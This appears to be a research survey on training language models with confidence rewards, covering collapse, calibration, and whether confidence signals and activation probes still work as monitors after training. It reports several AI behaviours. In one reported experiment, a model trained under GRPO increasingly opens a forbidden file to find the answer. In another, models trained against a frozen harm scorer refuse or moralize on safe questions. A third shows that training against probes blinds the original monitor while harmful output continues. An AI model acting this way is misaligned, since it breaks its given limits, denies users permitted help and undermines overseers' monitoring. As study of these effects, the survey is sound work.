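The starting model also affects how long training can continue. He et al. trained several models with the majority reward on the same 17,000 problems. The reward accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stayed above 80% throughout. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, but a version fine-tuned on example answers improved at first and collapsed later.

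These results complicate Zhang and colleagues' explanation of collapse, which is that confidence training eventually harms reasoning by suppressing the uncertain transition words that help a model reconsider its approach. The falling density of reasoning tokens in the code study fits this explanation. But He and colleagues note that the base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones and still collapsed sooner, so high starting entropy alone doesn't protect a model.

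Larger models did not last longer in these experiments. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. The strong result for Qwen3-4B in the code study is only weak evidence that size helps, because that study used self-certainty instead of majority votes and a version of the model that had already had further training.

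### Using collapse to choose a model

He and colleagues propose predicting which models will benefit from reinforcement learning with known answers by measuring how long they train on the majority reward before collapsing. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the first training step at which reward accuracy under the majority reward falls below 1%. A later collapse suggests that the model's confidence was better aligned with correctness at the start of training.

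Reward accuracy falls below the 1% threshold only if the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time to almost every problem. In the earlier six-answer example, the majority reward is wrong for both 15s (the right answer) and all three 18s, but it correctly gives the 12 a reward of 0, so reward accuracy is still one in six, or 17%.

He and colleagues measured how much seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families improved on AIME 2024 after one pass of training with known answers. Models that took longer to collapse generally improved more. The Model Collapse Step predicted this improvement better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common estimate of how much a model could gain.

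The test takes less compute with settings that speed up collapse. With a mini-batch of 1, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. By the paper's estimate, these runs needed 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with known answers. The order in which the models collapsed stayed fairly stable when the settings changed.

The correlation is based on only seven models, and their collapse times form two clusters, one at 14 to 22 steps and the other at 112 to 195. The correlation could mostly reflect the difference between those clusters, and the measure would then be less useful for choosing between two similar models.

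He and colleagues also say the test needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the majority reward with one based on the answer key. The training itself needs no key, but without one a researcher would have to detect collapse by another sign, such as near-perfect agreement among the answers. Successful sharpening also makes agreement nearly perfect, so agreement alone can't show whether the model has collapsed.

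## Does this training make models overconfident?

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. A confidence reward raises confidence by design, so whether the model becomes overconfident depends on how much its accuracy also rises. Training can also change how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a worse ranking is harder to fix than confidence that is too high overall.

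Sharpening can improve calibration before making it worse. In the earlier ten-problem example, the model's most common answer has a probability of 40% on every problem and is right on six of them. If we use vote share as the measure of confidence, the model starts out underconfident, with 40% confidence and 60% accuracy. It is calibrated on average when the vote share reaches 60%, and overconfident by 40 percentage points when the share reaches 100%.

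TTRL's average reward is the share of sampled answers that match the majority answer, so its training curve directly measures this kind of confidence. Once that share is close to 1, the model's overconfidence on the training problems is about equal to its error rate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.2% on AIME 2024 after TTRL trained it on those same questions. If its samples nearly always agreed by then, their agreement overstated the model's accuracy by about 60 points.

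There seem to be no published measurements of calibration error for models trained with Intuitor, RENT or TTRL. The closest evidence for Intuitor is a run by Lu and colleagues in which Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell to zero while its self-certainty rose. Any conversion of self-certainty to a 0-to-1 scale fitted before that training would have been badly overconfident afterward. Late in training, self-certainty also varied more from token to token within a response. *Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the drift toward overconfidence as a reason to combine Intuitor's reward with training on verified solutions.

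### A confidence reward with calibration results

In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) measured calibration before and after training a model on its own confidence. In their method, RLSF, a frozen copy of the model writes ten responses per question and scores them as Wang and Zhou did, by the gap between the top two token probabilities in the final answer. They rank the responses by this score, then either fit a reward model to the rankings and train the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or train the language model directly on ranked pairs with DPO.

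| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy, PPO | ECE before | ECE, PPO | ECE, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 | 61.1 | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 | 98.8 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 | 88.1 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4 | 78.1 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
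| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7 | 58.6 | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |

PPO lowered the calibration error in four of six cases and hardly changed it in the other two. DPO raised it in five. Training on the same confidence rankings can therefore improve or worsen calibration, depending on the training method.

Calibration improved most on ARC Easy, where the model had been mostly underconfident, so raising its confidence was the right correction. Only 3% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of its calibration error of 0.161. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 6.7 points and calibration error fell by 5.5 points, so the improvement could have come entirely from more correct answers, with no drop in confidence.

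Van Niekerk and colleagues also give an example in which the probability of a wrong answer fell from 0.993 to 0.712, but one example can't show a trend. They warn that RLSF may reinforce errors the model is already confident about. They don't report AUROC, so the effect on ranking is unknown. RLSF is also milder than Intuitor because its scores come from the starting model and cover only the final answer.

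### Five rounds of self-training

The most detailed study of level and ranking uses no reward at all. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers. This is supervised training, which makes the model imitate a given text, and nothing in the standard version favors confident answers. Each round had two steps:

1. The current model answered 3,000 trivia questions, with one sampled answer per question.
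2. The researchers trained the model on those answers for two passes, without checking whether they were right.

Sumit and colleagues ran five rounds with each of three random seeds and tested the models on 600 multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. The starting model was already extremely overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.573. Any change that lowered its confidence would therefore have reduced its calibration error, even if it left the model badly underconfident. To avoid this, they first calibrated the starting model by dividing its logits by a temperature of about 10.5, and they kept that temperature for the later rounds.

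| Measure | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, after calibration | about 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy among the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Accuracy and overall ranking barely changed, while confidence rose by about five points. But the most confident answers became less reliable. Of the 120 questions in the top fifth by confidence, the model got about 96 right instead of 104. AUROC hardly reflects this, but average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, with a clear drop in every seed.

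Ma, Lee and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses mainly need a model's most confident answers to be reliable, since people can review the rest. They call a model's confidence faithful if its most confident answers are more accurate than its answers overall, and if this advantage grows as the confidence cutoff rises. After five rounds of training, the most confident fifth of answers was still far more accurate than the average, but by a smaller margin than before.

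The drift had almost no effect on the measured expected calibration error (ECE). After five rounds, ECE was 0.090 with the original temperature and 0.089 with a temperature refitted on labeled questions. The test set is probably too small to show the difference, because with 300 held-out questions in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

### Why the model sharpened

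Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. If the answers are exact samples from the model, the expected update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. Training on A raises A's logit in proportion to $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, and training on B lowers A's logit in proportion to 0.7. The model samples A 70% of the time, so training on its samples changes A's logit by an average of $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$. More common answers are reinforced more often, but by less each time.

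The standard loop broke this balance in two ways. The first was nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.95, which always chooses a token whose probability is at least 0.95. If A has a probability of 0.96, training always pushes toward A, because B is never sampled to offset it. This applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, because more tokens reach the cutoff as the model becomes sharper.

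The loop also trained on each answer twice, and by the second pass the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the current model. In the extreme case, repetition makes the model memorize its one sampled answer to every question. If it initially gave A a 70% probability and B a 30% probability on many questions, it would become certain of A on 70% of them and certain of B on the other 30%. The average probability of A would still be 0.7, but the model would be sure of its answer to every question.

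Sumit and colleagues removed each cause separately and then both together. In the standard loop, the entropy of the written answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds, so the model kept 79.5% of its entropy per round. Sampling without truncation raised this to 85.6%, and training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later, although they ran that version only once. The model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions still moved, ending 7.3 points too low, so keeping the entropy of written answers constant doesn't ensure calibration on another kind of question.

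Other changes to the loop show that level and ranking can move separately:

| Training | AUROC | Drift in confidence | Accuracy among the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.800 |
| One pass per round | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.844 |
| Bonus for high entropy | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.908 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.883 |
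| Half the answers replaced with correct ones | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.881 |

Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. It improved the ranking but left the model underconfident. Sumit and colleagues corrected most of this underconfidence without labels by choosing the temperature at which the model's average entropy matched that of the calibrated starting model. This lowered ECE from 0.147 to 0.094.

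The variant closest to a confidence reward kept only the more confident half of each round's answers. Confidence rose by 0.046 with this variant and fell by 0.003 when the researchers kept a random half, while AUROC was about the same (0.725 and 0.721). This result comes from a single seed and one selection rule, so it is only suggestive.

The zero-gradient argument doesn't apply to a model trained on a confidence reward, because reinforcement learning multiplies each push by the answer's advantage. If answer A has probability 0.7 and advantage +1, and answer B has probability 0.3 and advantage −1, the average push toward A is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ instead of zero. Such a reward therefore sharpens the model even with exact samples and a single pass.

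### Repeated self-improvement

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, answer multiple-choice questions, criticize their own answers and revise them over several rounds. Calibration error tended to rise with the number of rounds, and by the fifth round the most confident answers were also less accurate.

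Most of these experiments changed only the prompt, so they show that repeated self-revision can raise confidence without training. Fine-tuning on self-correction examples lowered Llama-2's calibration error but raised the DeepSeek model's.

The size of the errors also limits what we can conclude from the study about competent models. Huang, Li and colleagues describe Llama-2's ECE as no higher than 0.7 and the DeepSeek model's as higher than Llama-2's. A model can be overconfident by 0.7 only if at most 30% of its answers are right, and random guessing among four options would get 25% right.

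Self-training that keeps only correct answers gives mixed results too. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) write that this kind of training carries a "substantial calibration cost". They ran three rounds of one such method, STaR, on six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models and measured confidence with P(True). ECE rose sharply only in Qwen-3-4B, from 0.093 to 0.273. It rose from 0.101 to 0.124 in Qwen-3-1.7B, fell slightly in Qwen-3-8B, and changed by less than 0.01 in all three Llama models. Qwen-3-4B's AUROC improved from 0.676 to 0.765 even though its calibration got worse.

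### Rewards for correctness also raise confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They describe this confidence as the probability of the whole response, but values this high are probably per-token averages.

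Besides ECE, they report a measure of overconfidence called positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics and three coding benchmarks, calculated from the separate results. (For mathematics with token probabilities, the paper's summary row gives a starting AUROC of 0.796 and a final ECE of 0.248, which don't match its own benchmark figures.)

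| Task and source of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, token probabilities | Before | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| | After | 60.4 | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence | Before | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| | After | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |
| Code | Before | 44.2 | 0.339 | 0.314 | 0.698 |
| | After | 51.4 | 0.287 | 0.339 | 0.767 |

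ECE fell in all three comparisons because accuracy improved, although Ma, Wen and colleagues conclude that the training makes calibration worse. ECE also fell in nine of ten further comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The evidence for greater overconfidence is PCE, which rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. Under the paper's formula, PCE is a part of ECE and can't exceed it, but the reported PCE is often higher than the ECE. The researchers may have averaged PCE only over answers in the overconfident bins. A rise would then mean that those bins became more overconfident, even if the model as a whole did not.

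Training raised AUROC on all three coding benchmarks but lowered it slightly in mathematics, where stated confidence ended up close to chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

The paper also argues that rewarding correctness inherently makes a model overconfident, because any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The proof in its appendix supports only the weaker claim that every distribution over correct responses is optimal, so a model that splits its probability among ten correct solutions does equally well. A model that is certain isn't overconfident if it is always right, but its certainty becomes a problem when it carries over to questions the model can't answer.

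### Falling entropy

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) links this overconfidence to the loss of entropy during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on problems with known answers and compared the average log-probabilities of right and wrong responses. Both rose, and the gap between them narrowed. Adding a term that lowered entropy even more strengthened both effects, while adding one that raised entropy weakened them. Because the researchers changed entropy directly, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be.

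A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking. If the average log-probability rises from −0.10 to −0.05 for right responses and from −0.20 to −0.10 for wrong ones, the gap halves, but every right response can still rank above the wrong ones. AUROC would be a better test of the ranking than the average gap.

Entropy can fall very early in training. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026), the model lost most of its entropy within 20 steps of GRPO training with correctness rewards. But greater accuracy doesn't require this loss. When Jin, Gao and colleagues adjusted training to keep entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the adjustment.

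### When the algorithm causes the overconfidence

The normalization in GRPO can make a model overconfident even when the reward favors honest probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the prediction equals the true probability.

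Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and GRPO compares two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 gets 0.25 more reward than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.9 gets 1.10 less. The average difference is $0.7 \times 0.25 - 0.3 \times 1.10 = -0.15$, so 0.7 is the better prediction. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in both cases the prediction with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. The average advantage of 0.9 is then $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, and training favors the overconfident prediction.

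In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation with 20 categories of questions, GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest or highest value available, 1% or 99%. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.292 with GRPO, compared with 0.036 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, 0.040 with RLOO and 0.038 with PPO. AUROC was 0.69 with GRPO and 0.72 with the other three, and accuracy was nearly the same for all four.

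This bias affects predictions of random outcomes and doesn't directly explain overconfidence in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. But it shows that poor calibration doesn't prove that the reward is bad. Intuitor and TTRL both use GRPO, so an experiment testing whether their rewards cause overconfidence should also vary the algorithm.

### How much to charge to the confidence reward

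Correctness rewards also raise confidence, so comparing a confidence-trained model only with its starting point exaggerates the effect of the confidence reward. A fair test would train the same model on the same problems, once with each reward, then compare ECE and AUROC at equal accuracy.

The code experiments described earlier come closest to isolating the reward's effect on the level of confidence, because they used the same model, the same problems and GRPO throughout. By step 100, training with test cases had raised the average log-probability only about a seventh as much as the confidence rewards had, and the confidence runs showed no matching gain in accuracy. Most of the excess confidence in this experiment can therefore be attributed to the confidence reward. However, the experiment covered only one small model, trained without a KL penalty, and the RLSF results show that a milder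 confidence reward can leave calibration unchanged or improve it.

There is no comparable estimate for ranking. Training Qwen3-8B with correctness rewards alone changed AUROC by −0.03 in mathematics and +0.07 in code, so a shift of that size after confidence training would not be enough to show that the confidence reward caused it.

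## Does a confidence signal still work as a monitor after it has been optimized?

Confidence can serve as a monitor, a signal that people or software use to notice when a model is wrong. The usual method is to set a cutoff. If an answer scores below it, the system can attach a warning, decline to answer, or send the case to a person. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 100. A random 100 would contain about 20 errors. If the 100 least confident answers contain 60, reviewers who check those catch three times as many errors. If training reduces that number to 20, using the signal is no better than choosing answers at random.

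### Goodhart's law as a testable claim

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. Training on confidence clearly makes a fixed cutoff less useful. Self-certainty rose so much in the code study that a cutoff just below the early average would probably flag hardly any answers by step 100. This is easy to fix by flagging the lowest-scoring tenth of answers instead of everything below a fixed number. A system that weighs the harm of a mistake before answering needs an actual probability that its answer is correct, so it would also need labeled examples to recalibrate its confidence.

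Losing discrimination is worse, because no cutoff can separate right answers from wrong ones when their scores overlap completely. The claim to test is therefore that training on a signal lowers its AUROC on the model's own answers to new questions, and lowers it more than training on known answers would.

AUROC weights all pairs of answers equally, while a system that answers only when it is confident depends most on the top of the ranking. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) adds a measure for this use, the prediction-rejection ratio. One sorts the answers from most to least confident, computes the accuracy of the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to all $n$, and averages these accuracies to get $A$. The ratio compares this average with the averages for a random order and a perfect one:

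$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{signal}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. Suppose two of four answers are right. If the answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, wrong, wrong, right, the ratio is 0.29. If they are wrong, right, right, wrong, it is −0.29. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The self-training experiments described earlier are a reason to report both the ratio and AUROC, because the most confident answers became less reliable while AUROC barely changed.

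### Two tests with opposite results

Zhao and colleagues compared the self-certainty of right and wrong MATH500 answers within each of two models, one trained with Intuitor and the other with GRPO on known answers. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, a test of whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. Self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better in the Intuitor model, with a lower p-value and a larger effect size, even though that model was more confident overall.

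The evaluation used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per problem. It therefore shows whether confidence separates the problems a model got right from those it got wrong, but not whether confidence would pick the better of two answers to the same problem. This is a serious limitation for best-of-N selection but matters less for a monitor, since a deployed model usually gives one answer to each question.

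Jin and colleagues ran a similar test on code and found the opposite. They took two models at step 105, one trained on self-certainty and one trained by GRPO with test cases, and sampled eight responses to each LiveCodeBench problem. Their effect size was the rank-biserial correlation, which is a rescaled AUROC:

$$r = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$$

An $r$ of 0 means chance-level performance, and an AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to an $r$ of 0.34. The GRPO model had the higher $r$ on all four measures: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the top two tokens. Models trained on the other three measures also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the GRPO model did.

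So the damage extended beyond the signal that training had rewarded. Training on self-certainty and then monitoring token entropy offers little protection, because both signals come from the same next-token probabilities.

Both papers show their effect sizes in figures and discuss only which model's effect is larger. The direction of each result is clear, but neither paper discusses how large the difference is or argues that it is big enough to matter to someone using the signal.

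Jin and colleagues attribute the weaker separation to training raising confidence equally for right and wrong answers, but this can't fully explain it. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change $r$. For $r$ to fall, either confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, or the scores within each group became more spread out relative to the gap between the groups.

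Training can also widen the confidence gap between right and wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) tested a different training method, ESMA, on Qwen models of several sizes. Confidence moved toward 1 for right answers and toward 0 for wrong ones, and AUROC rose to about 0.75 at every size. Training can therefore raise confidence in right answers and still improve the monitor, as long as confidence in wrong answers doesn't rise too.

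### What could explain the disagreement

The two confidence-trained models were probably at different stages of training. Intuitor's main run was short and ended close to its best accuracy, while the code model was well past its peak and its answers had become far shorter. The number of updates doesn't show which model had been optimized harder, because Intuitor's learning rate was 30 times the code model's.

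The shorter answers may explain the loss of discrimination. Many attempts at hard problems probably ran out of space at the start, when the average answer was close to the 8,192-token limit. An attempt full of false starts tends to score low on self-certainty and to be wrong. A model that writes a short, fluent program for every problem shows fewer such signs of difficulty. The GRPO model's answers stayed long and may have kept these signs. Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and repeating their comparison at step 50, near the model's best accuracy, would be an easy way to start.

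The choice of comparison model may matter just as much. Both studies compare the confidence-trained model with a GRPO model, so a difference could come from a change in either one. In the Qwen3-8B experiments described in the previous section, training on correctness slightly lowered the AUROC of token probabilities in mathematics and raised it in code. If GRPO had the same effects here, Intuitor would look better in mathematics and the confidence rewards would look worse in code, even if training on confidence had not changed discrimination at all. This is only a possibility, because the models and signals differ, but it matches the direction of both results.

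The effects of task and model are harder to judge because both differed between the two tests. Intuitor's test used a base model that solved about 61% of the problems, while the code test used a distilled reasoning model that solved at most about 15%. In the code test, the right answers come mostly from the easier problems, and a wrong program can be as fluent as a correct one. AUROC depends on which problems the model solves, though not directly on the proportion it gets right.

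The stage of training seems most likely to be the main cause, mostly because the code model had changed so much by step 105. If that is right, a confidence signal can still work after a short run and fail in a longer one, so a test at the end of a short run is weak evidence about a longer one. Separating the causes would require measuring the same model's AUROC before training, at the model's peak and after its decline, alongside a run with known answers on the same problems.

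### Training against a probe

Researchers have run more complete before-and-after tests on probes, although these probes detect harmfulness or dishonesty and not wrong answers. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its usual refusals to give fewer harmful answers. Most of the team works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. The probe reads the model's activations at layer 19 and gives each response $y$ a harm score $h_\theta(y)$. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

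$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[h_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta h_\theta(y)\big]$$

When a model is trained to lower a probe's score, the gradient can have two parts. The first makes low-scoring responses more likely, and the second changes the activations so that the same response gets a lower score. Using the probe as a reward involves only the first part, because the score enters training as a plain number. If the gradient passes through the probe, the second part also applies, and the model can lower its score without changing what it writes.

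Fel and colleagues then ran 1,000 held-out answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and safe responses, through each trained model. They checked whether the original probe still gave harmful answers the higher scores:

| How the score entered training | Updates | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.87 |
| Gradient through the probe | 50 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Same probe, as a reward only | 50 | 0.84–0.86 |
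| Gradient through the probe, Mistral | 400 | 0.30 |
| Reward from a frozen copy, Mistral | 400 | 0.85 |
| Reward from a frozen copy, Llama | 1,000 | 0.86 |

An AUROC of 0.30 is worse than guessing, because the probe usually gave the safe answer the higher harm score. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.70, but detecting the reversal requires labeled answers, which could instead be used to fit a better probe. New linear probes fitted to the same model reached between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on the layer, so the model's activations still contained the information about harm, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it.

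The 0.30 comes from a run eight times as long as the one that used the same probe as a reward, so those two figures shouldn't be compared directly. The comparison at 50 updates is fair and already shows a large difference. The long reward runs used a different score, based on the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe answers in a frozen copy of the starting model. Each setting was run only once, and for the long run that passed the gradient through the probe, the measurement excluded tokens whose activations had grown too large.

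Another test supports the explanation that the second part of the gradient caused the damage. Fel and colleagues took a training objective that scored responses with the frozen copy and added a penalty on the probe's output on the current model's activations. With the penalty, the original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

The shift in activations doesn't explain the failure by itself. The direction that separates average harmful from average safe answers turned by up to 62 degrees on Mistral when the gradient passed through the probe. It also turned by about 50 degrees when the reward came from the frozen copy, yet the original probe still scored 0.84. Since a probe can keep working after a large change in the model, the only way to know whether it still works is to test it on labeled examples.

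### Rewards read from a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad et al., 2026) introduced the method of scoring responses with a frozen model, using it to correct hallucinations. The model in training writes a response, the frozen model reads it, and a score computed from the frozen model's activations becomes the reward. Training can't change how the frozen model represents a given text.

Fel and colleagues also tried this method on a number puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B had to reach a target number by arithmetic and was instructed in the prompt not to read a file that contained the target. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe-based score from the reward nearly eliminated attempts that opened the file, and the share of puzzles the model solved without it rose to 96–98%.

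The original probe began with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on permitted and forbidden actions) of 0.98. After 150 updates, its balanced accuracy on saved attempts from the starting model had fallen to 0.57, close to chance, when the gradient passed through the probe. It stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other versions, including the one with the reward from a frozen model. Refitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

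Even in the better versions, the original probe's error rate rose from 2% to between 10% and 13%. Some of that increase may come from an overall shift in the probe's scores, which can lower balanced accuracy at a fixed cutoff without changing AUROC. Anyone who deploys the old probe without checking it would still get the higher error rate.

A monitor can also keep working while the model gets worse. In the long harmfulness runs with a frozen scorer, the models' responses to harmful prompts grew to the 256-token limit and turned into moralizing speeches or chains of refusal phrases. The models answered only 40% and 58% of safe questions that sounded dangerous. The original probe could still tell harmful text from safe text, but its score couldn't show that the model had stopped being useful. Intuitor's frozen scorer failed in a similar way when the model learned to pad its answers.

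### Fixed and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, introduced the method that Fel and colleagues used for comparison. The researchers trained models by passing the gradient through probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. In some runs they kept the probes fixed, and in others they continued to train the probes after every update of the model. The title's claim that monitorability is not lost depends on this refitting.

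The fixed probes behaved as Goodhart's law predicts. In the harmfulness experiments, the probe loss fell to zero, meaning the probes no longer detected harm in the activations, but an outside judge still scored the models' responses above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Updated probes reduced harmfulness much further. They also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

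After training with updated probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes from scratch and measured their AUROC on held-out examples:

| Trained against | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| One linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Sixteen nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

These figures show that a linear probe could still read the information in the models, but not that the probe from before training still worked. Fel and colleagues tested the original probe in their own runs with this method and found that it failed whether or not the training probe was updated. The two papers therefore agree on the facts, and "monitorability" holds only for someone who has labeled examples and refits the probe. The table is also slightly favorable because it reports the best layer for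 each model.

Refitting a linear probe may not always be enough. Fel and colleagues built a small artificial network and repeatedly located and removed the direction that carried an unwanted input. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear version of the information between removals, and a linear probe could explain 90% to 93% of the input's variance. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4%, but a small neural network could still explain 99%. The information had moved into products of several features, which a linear probe can't read.

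The language models showed little sign of this. In the harmfulness runs, nonlinear probes improved on refitted linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the improvement was similar in models trained without a harm penalty. But the result from the artificial network is a reason to try a nonlinear probe before concluding that the information is gone because a linear probe failed.

### Why the probe results transfer only partly

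Using confidence as a reward while keeping the gradient out of the signal may not be enough to preserve it as a monitor. Intuitor and the code study both do this, but this separation didn't hold up in the code study. There is also a structural reason to expect less protection.

A harmfulness reward changes which texts the model writes. The probe uses activations from a middle layer, and the reward doesn't directly push the activations for a given text in any direction. A confidence signal, however, is computed from the next-token probabilities, which reinforcement learning adjusts when it makes an answer more likely. With a confidence reward, the first part of the gradient is therefore enough to change the signal, because it narrows the distribution from which the signal is computed.

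A calculation with agreement signals shows how narrowing alone can ruin a monitor. Suppose a model has two sorts of problems. On one sort its usual answer is right and has a probability of 90%, and on the other its usual answer is wrong and has a probability of 50%. The monitor draws eight samples and counts how many give the usual answer. Under the ideal updates described earlier, with $\beta = 1$, each update multiplies the odds of the usual answer by $e$:

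| Ideal updates | Usual answer, when right | Usual answer, when wrong | AUROC from eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 95.3% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 99.97% | 99.75% | 0.51 |

The right answers stay more probable than the wrong ones throughout training here, so the exact probabilities would still separate them perfectly. But after six updates nearly every set of eight samples is unanimous, so the monitor's scores are mostly tied. Token-level signals don't have this sampling problem, since software computes them exactly. They have a similar one when the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks, because ordinary variation in wording and length can then be larger than the gap.

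Refitting doesn't apply directly either, because a probe has weights that researchers can fit again, while token entropy and self-certainty are fixed formulas. Researchers can choose a new cutoff or rescale the scores, but neither restores a lost ranking. The nearest equivalent would be to fit a new probe for correctness on the trained model's activations. That requires labeled answers, which confidence rewards were meant to avoid, but it may not take many, since the harmfulness probes needed 750 examples of each class. The models from step 105 of the code study would be good to test, since a successful probe would show that their activations still contain information about correctness that their output probabilities no longer reflect.

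There is less reason to expect success with correctness than with harmfulness. Harm is largely visible in the text, so a model that understands the text will tend to represent the harm. But a model often can't tell whether a long calculation it wrote is right, and correctness signals are weaker to begin with, with AUROCs mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 in the studies covered so far.

Fel and colleagues also measured their probes on fixed texts that the trained model hadn't written, while the two confidence tests used the models' own answers. Using fixed texts shows cleanly what training did to the model's internal representation, but a monitor has to work on what the model writes after training. A probe could keep its AUROC on old examples and still miss new kinds of harmful response that training had made common, so probes may work somewhat less well as monitors in use than these results suggest.

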